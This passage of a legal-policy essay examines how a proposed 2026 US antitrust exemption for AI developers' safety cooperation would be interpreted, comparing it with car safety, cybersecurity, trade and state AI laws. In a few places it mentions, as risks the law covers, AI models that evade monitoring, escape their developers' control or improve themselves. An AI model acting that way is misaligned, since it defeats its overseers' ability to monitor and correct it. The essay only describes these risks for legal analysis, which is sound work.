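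Developers could argue against the narrow reading by citing *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2018), a case about overtime pay. The Court gave exemptions from federal wage law a "fair" reading rather than a narrow one, because nothing in the law's text called for a narrow one. The comparison is a serious one because courts had long read the wage exemptions narrowly too. But lower courts must follow *Royal Drug* until the Supreme Court extends the newer approach to antitrust law.

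A company that claims an exemption usually has to prove that it applies. The Supreme Court followed this principle in *United States v. First City National Bank of Houston* (1967), when it required merging banks to show that they qualified for a special defence.

### When a cross-reference follows later amendments

Congress often borrows a definition from another law, and that law may later change. The Supreme Court explained how to read such cross-references in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), six weeks after it decided Oliveira's case. Farmers and fishermen in India sued an arm of the World Bank Group over damage from a power plant it helped finance. A 1945 law gave international organisations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity then, but Congress later allowed people to sue them over commercial activities.

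The Court held that the organisation had only the immunity that foreign governments have today. When a law refers to a general subject, such as the immunity of foreign governments, it adopts the law on that subject as it stands whenever a case arises. When a law refers to another statute by its title or section number, it normally adopts the text as it stood when the law was passed and ignores later amendments. The Court did not need this second rule to decide the case, so a lower court has slightly more room to question it.

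Suppose Congress passed an antitrust exemption in 2027 that defined artificial intelligence by citing section 9401(3), then rewrote that section in 2030 to cover only "Super Intelligence". The exemption would normally keep the old definition, so a company that looked up the section in 2037 would find a definition that did not apply to its agreement.

Congress can prevent this confusion by adding "as amended" or "as in effect on the date of enactment" to a cross-reference. The drafters of the 2026 antitrust bill face the same choice because the bill contains cross-references. In *New Prime*, the Supreme Court accepted that later amendments may count if the law gives readers fair warning that they must follow an outside source.

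### The British principle that a statute is "always speaking"

British judges generally treat an Act of Parliament as "always speaking", meaning they apply it to the world as it is when the case comes to court. In *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003), the House of Lords considered a 1990 Act that defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists had since learned to create embryos by cloning, without fertilisation. The judges held that the Act covered these embryos too, because Parliament had meant to regulate all live human embryos created outside the body and had not known that any could be made without fertilisation.

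Lord Bingham saw no conflict between this result and the rule that words keep their original meaning. In his example, a court could not apply an old Act about dogs to cats, but could apply it to animals that people only later came to regard as dogs. Gorsuch made a similar point about wages paid electronically. But the British judges looked past part of an express definition to serve Parliament's purpose, which an American court following the Somers decision would have found much harder.

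The British approach can also widen the meaning of "harm" in a statute. In *R v Ireland* (1997), the House of Lords held that "bodily harm" in an 1861 Act included recognisable psychiatric illness, which few Victorian legislators would have had in mind. If Parliament passed the AI Safety and Security Bill that a Commons committee has proposed, a judge might similarly extend "harm" to psychological damage that doctors had not recognised when the bill passed.

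The principle has limits when a case concerns a tax exemption. In *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v HMRC* (2023), a publisher argued that the exemption of "newspapers" from value added tax, a sales tax, covered the digital editions it had sold between 2010 and 2016 (strictly, newspapers were taxed at a rate of zero). The UK Supreme Court accepted that the law was always speaking but rejected the claim, because European law, which still governed those years, required a strict reading of such exemptions and did not allow Britain to extend them. A company in either country therefore has a harder time using an old word to escape a general rule.

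### An exemption "for AI safety", read ten years later

Suppose that in 2027 Congress exempts agreements among AI developers "for AI safety" from the antitrust laws without defining the phrase. In 2034 four developers agree not to release any companion chatbot that fails a shared test for encouraging self-harm in teenagers. A start-up that had built its product on one of the withheld chatbots sues in 2036, within the four-year limit, and the judge rules in 2037.

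By the time a dispute over a 2027 statute reaches court, politicians may use "AI safety" quite differently, and federal agencies may have spent a decade writing "Super Intelligence" instead. The judge should ignore both changes and ask what the phrase ordinarily meant in 2027. Lawyers for both sides would search documents from that period for evidence.

| Evidence of usage | For the developers | For the start-up |
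|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | "Safety" means protection from harm, with no minimum number of victims | General dictionaries may not define "AI safety", and many researchers used it for accidents and loss of control |
| Government documents | The British institute's founding paper counted psychological harm | The White House Accord of 2026 named cyber, biological and chemical threats but not harm to children |
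| Other laws | Britain's Online Safety Act protects children from material that encourages self-harm | California's 2025 law on frontier models uses "critical safety incident" for events such as loss of control |
| Politicians | Vance said that concerns about safety had not all gone "out the window", and accepted the need to protect children | Vance described "AI safety" as the theme of the Bletchley summit, which focused on the most capable models |

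Some of this evidence is weak, because the British documents are little guide to how Americans spoke and the Online Safety Act is not specifically about AI. The start-up's evidence has a different problem, which the Court identified in *New Prime*. Nobody doubted that an ordinary employee in 1925 had a contract of employment, so examples of that usage did not show that the phrase excluded contractors. Similarly, nobody doubts that "AI safety" in 2027 covered loss of control, but the start-up has to show that the phrase excluded harm to a single teenager.

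The judge would also have to decide whose usage counts. A casebook supplement from the legal publisher Carolina Academic Press describes the conflict between technical and ordinary meaning as partly a conflict between expert legislators and the ordinary reader. The exemption is addressed to AI developers, which favours the technical meaning and therefore the start-up. But parents and journalists in 2027 would readily have called a chatbot that encourages self-harm unsafe.

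The developers might have a slight advantage in an ordinary dispute, but they are claiming an antitrust exemption, so they must prove that it applies and the judge will read it narrowly. Both rules resolve doubt in favour of the start-up. Oliveira could rely on an exception to a general law because nearly all the evidence from 1925 supported him. The developers could not find such one-sided evidence for "AI safety", because researchers, parents and governments were already using the term in different ways.

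The developers would have a stronger case if they had agreed to pause training because their models had begun to evade monitoring. Researchers called such evasion a safety problem in 2027, and the Accord covered companies' monitoring of alignment. The start-up might then dispute the meaning of "for" if it found emails in which one developer welcomed the pause because its next model was running late. In *Bostock* the Court noted that Congress writes "solely" or "primarily" when it wants to exclude mixed motives, so the developers would say that a genuine safety purpose is enough. The start-up would again ask for a narrow reading. Latta's proposed amendment avoided this argument by requiring that companies act "exclusively" for a covered purpose, which would weaken the defense of the developer with the late model.

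The companies' lawyers have to predict all this in 2034, before any judge has ruled. Suppose they put the chance of winning at 60% and expect that customers and rivals could prove losses of $200 million. Courts triple antitrust damages, so a defeat would cost $600 million, and a 40% chance of defeat makes the expected cost $240 million. If the companies lost, they would also pay the plaintiffs' legal fees, and a court could make any one of the four developers pay the whole sum. Each company could avoid that risk by staying out of the agreement and releasing its chatbot.

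## Legal terms that lasted, and legal terms that were stretched

Congress has written "safety" and "security" into laws on many other subjects, some of them more than sixty years old. The experience of carmakers, software companies and steel importers under these laws helps show which wording keeps its meaning.

### "Motor vehicle safety" since 1966

Congress defined safety for cars in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of September 1966, and the definition is still in force. "Motor vehicle safety" means that a vehicle or its equipment performs "in a way that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents" caused by its design, construction or performance. The term also covers protection against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident, and "nonoperational safety", which concerns vehicles that nobody is driving. The purpose clause, which the U.S. Code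 (2015) traces to the same Act, is to reduce traffic accidents and the resulting deaths and injuries.

The office in charge changed quickly. Congress first gave the work to the Commerce Department, then five weeks later passed a law moving it to a new Transportation Department. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson assigned it to the National Highway Safety Bureau. Congress replaced the bureau in 1970 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2013), an official edition of the statute, still lists the agency as administrator. The definition did not change with these moves because it does not mention an agency.

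In 1994 Congress moved the whole Act to another part of the U.S. Code and trimmed its language. The notes in *Title 49—Transportation* list the words the revisers cut from the definition as unnecessary, such as "to persons" after "death or injury".

Congress made its substantive changes to the terms around "motor vehicle safety". In 2002 it excluded low-speed electric bicycles from the motor vehicles that must meet safety standards, and in 2012 it rewrote the definition of "motor vehicle equipment" to expressly include motorcycle helmets. In 1991 it told the transportation secretary to address rollovers, side impacts and child booster seats, which did not require redefining safety. The old wording has also covered software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars under the same law because of its Autopilot driver-assistance system.

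The definition lasted, but policy under it sometimes changed. In 1977 President Carter's administration ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seatbelts, and in 1981 President Reagan's administration cancelled the order before it took effect. Both administrations applied the same definition but disagreed about how much good the devices would do. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had not properly justified its reversal. Justice William Rehnquist, who agreed with only part of the decision, wrote that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reconsider its policies.

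Congress sometimes used the term to limit what later officials could do. In 1974 it put a fuel system standard into effect by statute. The transportation secretary could correct technical errors in the standard, but could otherwise amend or repeal it only after finding that the change would not "diminish the level of motor vehicle safety".

The comparison with AI is imperfect because the car safety law expressly does not exempt anybody from the antitrust laws, so its definition gives carmakers no defence if they collude. The definition also relies on the word "unreasonable", which works because the agency issues detailed standards that set out in advance what carmakers must do. Without such standards, AI developers would not know what an exemption for "unreasonable risk" covered.

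### "Cybersecurity threat" and its antitrust exemption

The Just Security article describes the 2026 AI bill as building on the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That exemption covers companies only when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help one another with them, for a "cybersecurity purpose".

A cybersecurity purpose is protecting an information system, or the information in it, from a "cybersecurity threat" or a "security vulnerability". The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2024) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action "on or through an information system" that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security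 control.

Congress wrote several exclusions into the Act. An action is not a threat if the First Amendment protects it, or if it "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" or of a consumer licence. Signing up to a website under a false name, against its rules, is therefore not by itself a cybersecurity threat. A defensive measure cannot destroy or substantially harm another party's system without consent. The Act also does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, dividing up markets or exchanging information about future competitive plans.

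The Act's definition of a threat describes an event and does not require a human attacker, so it fits some AI dangers that few people were discussing in 2015. Stealing model weights harms the confidentiality of information, and the break-in at Hugging Face was an unauthorised effort against a computer system. But a model that explains how to make a nerve agent endangers people and not information systems, so companies could not rely on the Act to exchange warnings about it.

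Distillation is a harder case because a foreign company that opens thousands of accounts to copy a model's abilities does not damage the model, and the developer's clearest complaint is often that the company broke its terms of service. If the accounts were consumer accounts and the company did nothing else wrong, the exclusion would apply. A lawyer could answer that the company also used deception to extract confidential information. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence on threats, told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he still "absolutely" wanted Congress to add definitions for distillation attacks. An in-house lawyer who has to decide quickly whether to approve a call to a competitor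 would probably want them too.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes two ways to update the law. Congress could add new kinds of attack and defence to the definitions, or make the language more general so that it also fits later technology. The paper notes that the Act does not specifically address AI, and that its definitions do not explicitly cover home routers and similar devices or the technology that runs physical equipment. The criticism about physical equipment seems too strong, since the definition of "information system" expressly includes industrial control systems.

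Congress has moved the definitions once, in December 2022, when it put them in the Homeland Security Act with the same wording. The 2015 Act's definitions section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, now refers to them there. Congress meant the move to be technical, but under the usual rule on references to numbered sections, a later change to the Homeland Security Act's definitions might not apply to the antitrust exemption unless Congress made that clear.

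The 2015 Act's wording has lasted better than its legal force. Congress set the Act to expire unless renewed. According to DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, it expired on 30 September 2025 during a government shutdown. Congress revived it on 12 November until 30 January 2026, when it lapsed again for several days. On 3 February the president signed a renewal that lasted until 30 September 2026. Fein (2026), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, notes that this renewal changed only the expiry date, not the substance. Another stopgap extended the law into December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

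Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a longer renewal. He wants an amendment that would bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is largely about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which tried under Biden to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The agency and the 2015 Act share the initials CISA, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing them. The Act's definition of a threat already excludes protected speech, but this didn't prevent the dispute because Paul wasn't objecting to the definition.

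Some legislators have tried changing the name. Peters sponsored one bill to renew the law unchanged and another to renew it as the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a renewal called the Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government Act. The Senate has not accepted either new name.

The lapses seem to have done less damage than supporters feared. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, although he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. His answer is fairly good evidence because he wants the law renewed and so had reason to exaggerate the harm. But he was describing a community that has shared information under this law for a decade, and rival AI developers who had never worked together would have more reason to wait before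 sharing.

On 1 November 2026, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep a ten-year renewal of the cyber sharing law that the House had put in its annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the provision, section 1706, would also add a statutory definition of AI. The Senate had not begun to debate its own version of the defence bill. The current extension ends on 11 December, the same day as the government's funding. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that in early December negotiators were discussing stopgap funding until late March. Previous extensions came with funding bills, so the exemption may again depend on a dispute unrelated to cybersecurity.

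### "National security" in trade law

No administration has avoided the term "national security". Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows the president to restrict imports after the commerce secretary finds that they "threaten to impair the national security". The term is as popular as it was in 1962, but presidents now use it to restrict imports that have little obvious connection with defence.

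Congress did not define the phrase. It gave officials a list of things to consider, beginning with the production needed for national defence. Officials must also recognise "the close relation of the economic welfare of the Nation to our national security" and consider unemployment, lost government revenue, and lost skills or investment when foreign competition displaces American products. Almost any industry losing sales to imports could use that part of the list.

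For decades presidents used the section mainly against imported oil. In 1975 President Gerald Ford raised the fees importers paid for oil licences, and a group of states and utilities sued, arguing that he could set quotas but not charge fees. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the government in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG, Inc.* (1976). The ruling widened the range of measures a president could take against a threat, but it did not widen the definition of a threat. The justices cautioned that they were not approving every possible measure, however remote its effect on imports, and they thought the section's conditions put real limits on the president.

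Those limits looked weaker in 2018. In a 2001 investigation of iron ore and semi-finished steel, the Commerce Department had read "national security" to include the welfare of industries critical to the minimum operations of the economy and government, but it found no threat. In January 2018 the department used the same reading, found that steel imports did threaten national security, and recommended restrictions that would let American mills run at about 80% of capacity. The defence secretary, Jim Mattis, told the department that the military needed only about 3% of American steel production. In March Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, and by June they covered imports from Canada, a military ally, and the European Union, most of whose members were also allies.

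Importers argued in court that Congress had given the president its own power over trade without meaningful limits. The lower courts considered themselves bound by *Algonquin*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020. In 2025 Trump raised the steel and aluminium tariffs to 50% for most countries and used the section to put tariffs on imported cars, copper, and timber products such as kitchen cabinets and bathroom vanities.

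The administration has a reasonable defence. Congress tied national security to the economy in the text, so a president who protects a struggling industry is acting on a concern the list includes. On this view, the term was always this broad and nobody stretched it. But earlier governments had the same text and did not apply it to cabinets. The text let each president decide how far to go, and courts had almost no basis for reviewing that decision.

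A differently worded rule led to a different conclusion about the same tariffs. The world trade agreement also lets countries restrict trade for their "essential security interests", but only in listed circumstances, such as trade in arms or "war or other emergency in international relations". In December 2022 a World Trade Organization panel found that the steel and aluminium tariffs did not meet the "war or other emergency" condition. The list gave the panel a test to apply, but the United States rejected the ruling and kept the tariffs.

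Suppose Congress exempted agreements among AI developers "for national security". Three companies might agree to stop selling their cheapest models and argue that higher revenue would pay for the research America needs to stay ahead of China. Under the reasoning in the steel report, that is a national security purpose. A judge would be less generous to the companies than courts have been to the president, because the companies would have to prove that the exemption applied. But if the exemption let the attorney general certify that an agreement served national security, the term might be stretched as it has been under section 232.

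### What recent AI laws use in place of "safety"

Legislators writing AI laws since 2024 have mostly kept "safety" for titles and labels. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, turns on "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

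- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law uses the phrase "critical safety incident" and lists the events that count, so a court does not need to decide what "safety" means. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful federal government activity.

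Legislators passed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version used the term "critical harm" and set the minimum at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments, which became law in March 2026, replaced the term and the number with California's. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares these texts with an earlier California bill, SB 1047, and with the European Union's AI Act.

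| Text | Term | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | Critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
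| EU AI Act (2024) | Systemic risk | No number | No number |

The numerical thresholds come from bargaining, and nobody has a theory of why the line should fall at 50 victims. They still make the laws hard to stretch, because an official who dislikes a chatbot's politics cannot plausibly link the chatbot to 50 deaths. SB 1047's definition ended with a looser clause covering other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. SB 53 omits that clause.

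Fixed numbers have drawbacks. The companion chatbot that encourages self-harm would fall outside these American definitions even if it contributed to 200 deaths over several years, because no single incident would be large enough. Inflation also lowers the real value of the dollar threshold without any vote. If prices rose by 3% a year, $1 billion would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years, so the law would gradually cover smaller disasters.

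In May 2026 Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a bill on transparency and accountability for the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The draft Great American AI Act would bring "catastrophic risks" into federal law by requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they deal with those risks. It would also have developers report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that was out of date within five months of the draft's appearance.

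The European Union chose a much wider term. "Systemic risk" in its AI Act means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The Act lists safety here but does not define it separately. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 names four risks that developers should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The law presumes that a model is among the most capable if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and the European Commission can change that figure without new legislation.

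All of these laws require developers to do something, such as publish a plan or report an incident. A company under such a duty wants a narrow definition, and the regulator usually wants a wide one. An antitrust exemption reverses the company's interest, because each risk added to the definition is another subject on which it may make agreements with its rivals. The phrase "the society as a whole" may be tolerable in a law that requires risk assessments, but in an exemption it would protect almost any agreement that claimed to serve the public.

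### Dropping a term and stretching it

People can ruin a statutory term by dropping it or by stretching it. They drop a term when they dislike the label, whatever it covers, as the British and American governments did with "safety". Drafters can guard against this by basing a law's operative provisions on events such as death, injury, damage and unauthorised access, since few politicians campaign against those words. If the label becomes unpopular, legislators can then replace it and leave the rest alone, as Peters proposed for the cybersecurity law. His difficulties show that good wording cannot protect a law that needs regular votes to stay in force, because any senator who objects can hold up the renewal.

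People stretch a term when they like it and want it to cover more. A closed list of harms, with a minimum size and a named cause, is the hardest to stretch. An open term with a list of factors to consider is much easier, especially when the official who benefits from a broad reading also decides whether the term applies. Exclusions also help if they rule out the abuse people are likely to attempt. For example, the 2015 Act's ban on exchanging competitive plans probably does more to stop a cartel than its definition of a threat.

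The wording that best prevents a legal term from being stretched also goes out of date fastest. A closed list written in 2015 would have left out distillation, and even the fairly general words that Congress chose leave it unclear whether distillation is covered. The car safety law avoided much of this problem because its general words about harm apply only to a physical object, and Congress could change what counted as a motor vehicle without redefining "motor vehicle safety".

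AI laws lack such a stable object, now that the president has asked for a new legal definition of the technology. California has nevertheless tried something similar to the car law. SB 53 directs a state agency to review its definition of "frontier model" every year, but the review does not cover "catastrophic risk."

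## The 2026 antitrust bill and its definition of "AI security risk"

The 2026 antitrust bill defines "covered artificial intelligence security risk" as a list of dangers. Like California's SB 53, it does not define "safety" or "security" in general. The bill would let rival developers work together only on the listed dangers.

### Sponsors, drafting and status

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026 as S. 5105. Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced it in the House as H.R. 9914. By 29 July the House bill had five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The cosponsors included Jay Obernolte and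 Lori Trahan, who had drafted the Great American AI Act.

The sponsors took advice from the Law Reform Institute, which had written its own proposal in 2025. The institute's president, Tim Schnabel, co-wrote the Just Security article, which makes the fullest public case for the bill. The sponsors' joint press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), lists endorsements from groups with very different politics, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaign against catastrophic risks from AI, and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Google is the only leading AI developer on the list.

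Schiff and Banks had also tried to add the exemption to the Senate's annual defence bill through an amendment they submitted on 13 July. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Congress had still not agreed on a final defence bill at the start of December, so it is unclear whether any such provision will become law that way.

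The separate bills, S. 5105 and H.R. 9914, went to the Senate and House Judiciary Committees, according to PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing of artificial intelligence* (2026). Neither committee appears to have acted since. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That does not necessarily hurt the bill, since two of its four lead sponsors are Democrats. Whitesides has also become a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, so he evidently does not object to the word "safety", although his bill's title omits it.

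The bill's opponents come from both parties and from industry. In September lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest AI developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. In October the Trump administration called the companies' request for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together "moat-digging", according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). The July bill is narrower than that request, but it would also permit some joint slowdowns, so the same officials might well oppose it.

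### The six covered risks

Under the U.S. Senate text, a covered AI security risk is the potential for any of the following, at any stage from an AI system's development to its release:

- (A) A "covered nation", or an entity that it owns, controls or directs, steals, distils, weaponises, trains, develops or deploys AI in a way that poses a significant threat to national security.
- (B) AI substantially facilitates the development or deployment of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
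- (C) AI disrupts or damages critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, with a reasonably likely and significant impact on security or on national public health or safety.
- (D) AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, contain, control or shut it down.
- (E) AI improves itself, or substantially helps AI to do so, in a way that creates a substantial risk of a consequence in (A) to (D).
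- (F) AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of a consequence in (A) to (E), or that benefits a covered nation or is under its direction or control.

The covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. "Unauthorised access" includes copying a model's weights, tampering with its training data and systematically querying the model to distil it.

The sponsors present the bill mainly as a defence against the first of these risks. The Office of Senator Jim Banks announced it in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), whose headline goes on to mention combating "Chinese Espionage". The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, cites Anthropic's finding that Chinese labs used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges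 with its models. None of the four sponsors mentioned loss of control in his statement for the joint release, although several endorsers did. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI named "a serious loss of control" as one of the two worst threats.

Risk (D) is loss of control, in almost the sense that alignment researchers use, and it does not require a human attacker. The bill mentions "unauthorized, deceptive, evasive, or malicious activity involving such artificial intelligence" only as an example of how people might lose control. The definition covers only loss of control by those with "authority or responsibility" for the system, so it excludes a thief who can no longer switch off a stolen model. Risk (E), self-improvement, is the concern behind the employees' open letter of July 2026, but the bill covers it only if it is likely enough to lead to one of the other dangers.

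A plaintiff could point to the mismatch between the term "AI security risk" and the risks listed under it, citing *Bond v. United States* to argue that a "security risk" ordinarily requires an enemy. The argument would probably fail, because risk (D) describes the danger in detail, and reading it to require an enemy would mean ignoring most of its text.

The wording is less precise elsewhere. The federal bill uses "substantial", "substantially" and "significant" without defining them, whereas SB 53 sets numerical minimums for casualties and damage. The federal bill also does not define "offensive cyber weapon", although a program that finds weaknesses in software can serve defenders and attackers equally well. Companies that wanted to cooperate on such a program would have to decide for themselves whether it was a weapon.

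### Changes since Latta's amendment

Latta had proposed an earlier version in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June. It shares most of its wording with the July bill, so the differences show what the drafters reconsidered. Schiff and Banks submitted an intermediate version as an amendment on 13 July. It appears in the Congressional Record on a page titled *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), after an unrelated resolution.

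| Provision | Latta, 18 June | Schiff and Banks, 13 July | Bill, 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Frontier model risks | Adversarial threats and AI security risks | Adversarial threats and security risks |
| First risk in the list | Weapons | Weapons | Hostile states |
| Hostile states "distil" AI | Not in that risk | Not in that risk | Added |
| Harm to infrastructure | Includes "national economic security" | Includes "national economic security" | Omits it |
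| Self-improvement | "Reasonable risk" of three other dangers | "Reasonable risk" of three other dangers | "Substantial risk" of four other dangers |
| Notice of a joint delay | Attorney General and FTC | Attorney General | Head of the Antitrust Division |
| What companies may do about a delay | Exchange information or assistance to coordinate strategies | Exchange information or assistance to coordinate strategies | Coordinate or enter into agreements |

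The bill's title changed more than its contents. The title's wording went from "frontier model risks", which could include anything that goes wrong with an advanced model, to "adversarial threats", which suggests a foreign enemy. But all three versions cover loss of control and self-improving AI, and the official statement of the bill's purpose still refers to "artificial intelligence frontier model risks".

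Latta had included distillation only as a kind of unauthorised access. The July bill also lists it among the things a hostile state might do, which matters when access is lawful. Suppose a Chinese state laboratory downloads an American open-weight model, as the licence allows, and uses its outputs to train a military system. The laboratory's access was arguably authorised, but it has still distilled the model, so American developers could cooperate under risk (A) if the threat to national security was significant.

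Moving hostile states to the top of the list widens the self-improvement clause, which refers back to the risks before it. In Latta's version, that clause covered AI that might improve itself and then contribute to weapons, infrastructure failures or loss of control. It now also covers AI whose self-improvement creates a substantial risk that a hostile state will steal or weaponise AI. The order otherwise seems to make no difference, since any one of the six risks is enough to meet the definition.

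At the same time, the drafters replaced "reasonable risk" with "substantial risk" in that clause, which is a higher and clearer threshold. In ordinary legal usage, a reasonable risk is often one that a person may properly take, which is why the car safety law of 1966 protects people against "unreasonable" risk. Latta presumably meant a risk that a sensible person would worry about, but the wording could have led to disputes.

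In Latta's text, "national economic security" was part of a familiar phrase from the standard federal definition of critical infrastructure. That definition, from 2001, covers systems whose loss would have a debilitating impact on security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. The July bill repeats the phrase but omits "national economic security." If an AI system stopped card payments for two days, shops and banks could lose billions of dollars without anybody being hurt. Latta's version would clearly have covered that risk. Under the July bill, companies would have to argue that "security" alone includes economic security, and a plaintiff would reply that Congress used the standard phrase and left those words out.

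The omission makes the exemption harder to broaden. Section 232 of the trade law connects "national security" with economic welfare, which lets officials interpret the term broadly. AI developers would have an incentive to argue that their profits were part of economic security.

The change in the last row of the table matters most for a joint pause. Latta's text protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate strategies, but it did not clearly protect the resulting agreement to hold a model back, which is the part most likely to break the law. The July bill expressly protects agreements to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI.

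### How the exemption would work

The bill treats exchanges between companies differently from delays. Companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk without telling the government, provided they acted in good faith and solely for security. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another its engineers to fix a shared weakness. A company that receives help would also need reasonable internal controls to keep that help from being used for other purposes. If a developer's safety team learned about a rival's unreleased model and passed the details to its sales staff, the developer could lose the bill's protection.

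#### Exclusive purpose

The bill treats a purpose as exclusive if "not more than an insubstantial part of the relevant action" has other purposes. A developer that joined a pause because its models were evading monitors might still qualify even if it was mildly relieved that the pause came when its next release was running late.

The bill does not explain how to measure part of an action. U.S. tax law uses similar words for charities, which must operate "exclusively" for charitable purposes but may devote an insubstantial part of their activities to something else. In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that a single substantial purpose of another kind disqualifies an organization from such an exemption, however many good purposes it has. A judge who followed that approach would ask whether commercial advantage was a substantial reason for the pause, even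 if safety was the main one, and plaintiffs would search the companies' emails for evidence of that motive.

Latta's definition depended on how companies used the information or assistance they exchanged. That works for a warning about a security flaw but not as well for delaying a model's release, since a developer that holds a model back is not using any information. The July wording depends on the action, so it suits both.

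#### Notice before a joint delay

Companies that want to jointly delay or limit AI must first send the Assistant Attorney General in charge of the Antitrust Division a written notice giving the specific covered risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill sets no waiting period, so the companies could start the delay as soon as they had sent the notice. Companies planning a large merger, by contrast, must usually notify the government and then wait 30 days. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay. It does not require the Justice Department to reply, and the lack of a reply does not mean the department has approved the agreement.

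This suits an emergency, and Just Security's case for the bill depends on speed. But nobody outside the department would know about the delay, because the notice is exempt from freedom of information requests and officials must withhold it from the public. A start-up that had planned its product around a delayed model might never learn why the model was late.

The secrecy clause allows the information to be used "solely for the purpose of section 4", the section on injunctions by the Attorney General. If a rival sued for damages, a company would need to prove that it had sent the notice on time, and the clause leaves unclear whether it could use the notice to do so. The clause appears under a heading about disclosure and was probably meant to restrict only officials, but its wording does not say so.

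The FTC would receive no notice of the agreement. It could still sue under its own antitrust powers, and the companies could then claim the exemption. But the FTC would have to learn of the agreement some other way, because the Justice Department apparently could not pass on the notice for that purpose. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has been one of the most prominent sceptics of an exemption.

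#### Affirmative defence

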